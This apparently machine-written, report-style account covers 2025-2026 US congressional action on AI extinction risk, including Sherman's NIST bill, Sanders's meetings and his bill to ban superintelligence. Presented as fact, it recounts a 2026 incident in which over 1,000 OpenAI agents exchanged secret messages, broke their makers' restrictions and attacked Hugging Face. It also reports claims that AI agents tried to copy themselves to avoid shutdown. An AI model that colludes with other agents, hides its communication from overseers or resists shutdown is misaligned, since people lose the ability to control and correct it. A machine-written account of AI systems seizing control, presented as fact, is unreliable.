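The bill would give NIST a new research programme, but nothing in Sherman's office's description requires AI companies to use its methods or to stop training a model that fails a test. The halt agreement, by contrast, would cap training runs and put the world's advanced chips under inspection. Sherman's bill is also far weaker than the permanent ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed that September, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

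Rep. Brad Sherman's office recalled that Elon Musk and others had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI research, and wrote, "The pause didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely." Sherman may still think a pause would be desirable, but he used the book to describe the danger and then proposed something that its authors consider hopelessly inadequate by itself. Several of the book's endorsers and reviewers had also separated its warning from its remedy.

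The part of the bill about preventing AI from forming its own goals would in effect fund alignment research. MIRI had already concluded that this research was moving too slowly, and a few million dollars probably wouldn't change its opinion. The part about monitoring could help the authors more. If government scientists caught a system pursuing goals nobody had given it, they might persuade officials who wouldn't take MIRI's word for it.

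Such methods might also help to enforce an agreement. In the newsletter that discussed Sherman's bill, MIRI announced a plain-language summary of its research on how countries could check one another's compliance. One task it covers is evaluating what AI models can do. The NIST programme would mostly examine what models are trying to do, which is probably harder to determine, but inspectors would want to know both.

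MIRI welcomed the bill as a "positive sign that policymakers are beginning to recognize catastrophe-level risks". It added that the bill was domestic and that MIRI "strongly" believed international coordination was necessary, since an American research programme would not restrain a developer in another country. This response was gentler than the advice on the book's website, where MIRI had warned against taking smaller steps first. MIRI did not say that the bill would make anyone safer, nor did it ask its readers to call their representatives to support it.

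## Bernie Sanders, the 2026 briefing and the bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, went much further than Sherman. In early 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed him on superintelligence, and he published a video of the meeting. In the following months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Sanders consulted several scientists better known than Yudkowsky or Soares. That September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

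### The meeting and the video

MIRI reported the briefing in its March newsletter but did not give the date or place, or name the other researchers. The newsletter advertised a protest "this Saturday, March 21st", so the briefing took place before then. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, had recently appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI, almost certainly the same video.

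The meeting was probably in California, not on Capitol Hill. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced on 4 February that he would travel there that month (*Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*). He spoke at Stanford University on 20 February after meetings with industry leaders, whom Gambino did not name in *‘Slow this thing down’*. MIRI's office is in Berkeley, not far from Stanford, but Sanders could have met the authors in Washington before or after the trip. No other member of Congress is known to have taken part.

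This is still the best-documented meeting between the authors and a member of Congress, because Sanders made it public. MIRI said a two-minute excerpt went viral on Twitter and a nine-minute version was also available. No transcript or detailed written account of either is known. The written sources confirm the subject of the conversation, but not what Sanders asked, how the authors answered or whether they urged him to support the halt agreement.

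### What Sanders already believed

Before the book came out, Sanders was already worried about losing control of AI. In an interview in the summer of 2025, he said that "very, very knowledgeable people", including one he had talked to that day but did not name, feared AI would come to dominate society. He called this prospect "kind of the doomsday scenario" and insisted that it was not science fiction.

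On 18 November 2025, Sanders discussed AI at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose work underlies modern neural networks. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) emphasised jobs and the lack of regulation. But according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, Hinton also explained why an AI might resist its makers. He said that AI agents able to set their own sub-goals would try to stay in existence, and would seek more control because control helps with almost any task. He added that some agents had already tried to copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being switched off.

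Sanders had therefore heard an important part of the extinction argument from Hinton about three months before he probably met Yudkowsky and Soares. They could still have told him something new, because they put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 95%, while Hinton has put it at 10% to 20%, and they want governments to stop the work altogether. If the meeting influenced Sanders, it may have changed his mind about what the government should do more than it persuaded him of the danger.

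Sanders gave little sign that he was considering a ban when he announced his California trip. He complained that a few billionaires were deciding humanity's future "behind closed doors" while working people had no say. At Stanford he said Congress and the public had "not a clue" how fast AI was coming, and called for action to "slow this thing down". It is unclear whether he had met the authors by then.

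### From data centres to a ban

On 25 March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced his first AI bill after the meeting, a moratorium on new data centres. The bill would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). It went to the Commerce Committee.

A construction ban would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could keep training larger models in the data centres they already had. The halt agreement would put those data centres under inspection. But Sanders's approach had a political advantage, because people who objected to data centres for other reasons could also support it. In a later poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

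The protest MIRI had advertised took place in San Francisco four days before the bill. Its organisers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major laboratory did, and Soares was due to speak. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the protest as a step towards public activism by a movement that had mostly relied on research and persuading powerful people. Most people its reporter talked to feared an AI takeover, but several speakers were more concerned about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. Sanders and the book's authors were now both looking for public support, but there is no evidence they planned this together.

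Sen. Bernie Sanders argued for slowing down AI development mostly by quoting the industry. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office cited the 2023 letter in which Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others asked for a six-month pause. It added that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently favoured slowing down if other countries did the same.

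That condition requires China's cooperation, which Sanders took up next. On 29 April he held a discussion at the Capitol with American researchers and, by video link, Chinese researchers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that it lasted about 75 minutes and was livestreamed. The speakers included Max Tegmark, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan from China. Sanders compared AI development to "a runaway train with no brakes".

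The event drew attacks from several directions. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, quotes a Washington Post editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" and a Fox News report accusing him of cosying up to Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also criticised him. Bender and Hanna (2026), critics of the AI industry who regard talk of extinction as part of its hype, mocked his "descent into doomerism" in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. MIRI's November agreement, which depends on Washington and Beijing checking each other's compliance, would have given opponents of cooperation with China even more to attack.

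In May, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* that President Trump and Xi Jinping should let leading scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines", or behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to show. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, to be paid into a public wealth fund. The fund would give the public a share of the industry's success, much of which the halt agreement would prevent.

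Sanders became more demanding after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported on 10 August that he had written to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development. He warned that lawmakers would step in if the companies did nothing. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban on superintelligence before.

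In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited the summer's events to explain the bill. It said more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exchanged secret messages and broken the company's restrictions, and quoted one as writing, "We should obey collective". It also listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous. It did not mention the book, its authors or the meeting.

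When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas. Soares had been using much the same comparison for a year. Sanders may have picked it up from him, but the comparison is too common to prove that he did.

### The bill and the halt agreement

The table compares the bill's main provisions with MIRI's November 2025 text. It relies on Sanders and Casar's summaries of the bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and in the introduction announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

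| Subject | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Halt agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the resulting system can do |
| Pause | Advanced AI development stops until a new federal department has rules and a review process | The training limits could stay in force for decades |
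| Existing models | The department monitors them and supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities | People may keep using them, but further training is limited |
| Chips | Export controls | A register and inspections for clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| Research | A halt to AI developing new AI in place of humans | Restrictions on research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips |
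| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Sanctions, then cyber operations and military strikes as a last resort |
| Other countries | US policy must be to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere | The United States and China jointly run and police the agreement |

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the book's, which covers only AI far beyond the best humans. In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might cover products already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The announcement made when the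 bill was introduced used the narrower definition in the table, which is less likely to cover existing systems.

Under either definition, the government has to judge what an AI can do. A company may not know this until it has trained the system, and the system might hide its abilities during testing. MIRI's limit on computing power is cruder and would weaken as algorithms improve, but it is easier to enforce in advance, because inspectors can check chips and electricity use without understanding the model. The sponsors' summaries mention neither a limit on computing power nor a register of chips.

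Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object most to the new department's duty to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". By their argument, the department would have to act before anyone built a superintelligence, because afterwards would be too late. The pause and the monitoring of advanced systems might let it act in time. But the pause ends once the department has rules, and companies could then seek approval for systems that the halt agreement would forbid them to train. How much the bill resembles a halt would therefore depend on who ran the department and how much evidence of safety they required.

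Casar also described the danger differently, saying superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Yudkowsky and Soares reject the first possibility because they think nobody would be able to wield it. The difference matters for policy because a government that mainly fears the wrong owners might decide to build superintelligence itself, while one that accepts the book's argument would not.

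Even so, a Department of Artificial Intelligence backed by criminal penalties would be a reasonable start on the domestic enforcement that the halt agreement requires of each country. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements abroad, though Congress can't make China accept one. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI.

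Several people working at AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", which is close to the book's claim. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain and said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

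Other members preferred milder measures. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The act would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents. The following week, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited people who thought only one proposal had a chance before 2027. Democrat Amy Klobuchar was drafting it with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

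### The senators' briefing

On 9 September Sanders invited senators to a private briefing the following week. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it would be bipartisan and address the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed three speakers for the one-hour session on Capitol Hill: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The list did not include Yudkowsky, Soares or anyone else from MIRI. Sanders knew both authors and was about to introduce a bill close to their position, so he could easily have invited them. He may have preferred speakers whom sceptical colleagues would find harder to dismiss, but he is not known to have explained his choice.

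None of the announced speakers came from the AI companies either. At the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023, by contrast, technology executives had discussed what rules they could accept. House Speaker Mike Johnson still favoured that approach and wanted Congress to meet with the heads of the leading companies.

Members of both chambers attended the briefing on 16 September. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, which relies on NBC News, reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. No full attendance list is known, and the public accounts come from what participants told reporters afterwards.

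Hinton told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year, and not much more, to set up safeguards. He said AI had begun to design better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face attack a small Chernobyl. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought these were the last minutes to gain real control of AI agents. Kennedy said the danger was that AI would stop being a tool and improve itself until it became an independent species. It is remarkable for a Republican senator to come so close to the extinction argument, but he had just heard it from Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra, so nothing suggests he got it from the book.

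Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, compared the recent events to science fiction and said that humans must control AI, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, which also relays NBC's reporting. Sanders told NBC that he saw a growing sense of urgency among his colleagues.

Within hours, the Senate considered a request to pass the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to build in a way to shut them down. The Senate can pass a bill immediately if no member objects, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that hasty action on a technology Congress did not understand could kill innovation and set the country back decades. HuffPost Greece says Hinton made the request, which must be a mistake, because only a senator can. A week later, Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence,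 a far stronger measure.

### Why Congress paid more attention

Some members were worried about human survival before the summer. In April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked them whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act and find "the house is on fire" in ten years. Others asked about fake pornography, AI in the war with Iran and chatbots handling government data.

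The book had been out for seven months by then, and it may have influenced some of these questions. But many members had a more immediate reason to worry. They talked about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just said was too good at breaking into computer systems to release widely.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents worked together against their makers' instructions, something the book could only predict. The attack clearly prompted several later actions. PBS News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack. On 30 September, his Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI.

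Congress did not respond immediately. On 4 September, the day after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were occupied with other matters. The Senate was on recess until 14 September, which explains only some of the silence, because members can send letters and make announcements from outside Washington. They soon did plenty of both during that recess.

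Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September after three years working there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The next day, according to Hindustan Times, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal regulator, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China. Sanders sent his invitation the same day. On 12 September Amodei urged companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours.

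Cruz and David Sacks questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision was his own. If he did coordinate with the nonprofits, advocates would deserve some credit for the change in Congress, but no evidence of this has come to light. It is also unknown whether the book influenced him.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that also campaigns about AI risk, later judged that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had done more than anything else to build support in Congress. It offered no survey of members, but the timing is consistent with that view. The judgement is also more credible because the group belongs to the same movement as MIRI and might have been expected to credit the movement's campaigning.

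These events explain the sudden interest of Sanders's colleagues better than they explain his bill, which he announced five days before Coxon resigned. The attack on Hugging Face can explain why he announced it in September, as his office said, but not why he chose a ban, since other senators drew different conclusions from the same attack. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the harm their products cause, like any other manufacturer. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, focused on the weakness of the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge.

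Sanders probably chose a ban because he had already spent a year hearing that humans might lose control of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares were among the people who warned him of this, but Hinton reached him earlier and Tegmark worked with him more often. ControlAI, which was also briefing congressional offices, wanted a worldwide ban too. The book could have contributed to the bill through the early 2026 meeting, or through Casar, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says it convinced him. Neither sponsor is known to have credited the book.

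The book could not have prompted Sanders's warning in the summer of 2025 unless he had seen the manuscript. It could have influenced his spring proposals, but they also followed from his older campaign against technology billionaires. Coxon's resignation is much more likely than the book to have prompted most of the members who first spoke about extinction in September 2026, since they had publicly ignored the book for a year.

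By then senators could also hear similar arguments on the record from other people. At Hawley's hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, warned that companies were racing to build AI better than the best humans at everything. In his published testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% and said it could produce swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is known to have testified.

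Congress remained divided despite the increased attention. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes splits within both parties. Johnson warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China, which put him at odds with Luna. Sanders wanted a ban, while other Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports. The House had only four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan Senate talks, which covered much milder rules than a ban.

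### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by 80,000 Hours' count. 80,000 Hours ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash, so the result is weak evidence that voters want to ban superintelligence. But four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

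The new majority is too small to pass the ban over Trump's opposition. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if every House member voted, 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Democrats are also not united behind Sanders's bill.

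Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce their bill after the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, because bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends. As far as is publicly known, no committee had held a hearing or vote on it by early December. In the new Congress, Democrats will chair the committees that decide which bills get a hearing, which should at least make a hearing on the ban easier to get.

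Sanders has continued to call for a ban on superintelligence. When Meta's AI chief warned after the election that superintelligence was arriving, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to ban it, stop new data centres and pause advanced AI. Common Dreams also quotes Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, as saying that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, and that a pause and a ban could not wait until 2027. When AP covered the April roundtable, it reported her concerns about the war with Iran, energy use and the climate.

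Investigations may come sooner than a ban, because the majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. But *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) shows members pursuing many other complaints against technology companies. In late November, Casar and other House Democrats asked for an investigation of Google over how it treats schools that disable AI for students. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. His inquiry could help MIRI indirectly, because the agreement MIRI proposes would depend on governments knowing where the chips are.

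80,000 Hours expects Congress to begin with measures both parties already like, such as stronger export controls and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. It thinks winning a veto-proof majority would take another shock as large as the Hugging Face attack. It predicts that "ban superintelligence" will become the slogan if such a shock comes, and it advises people to draft the legislation now.
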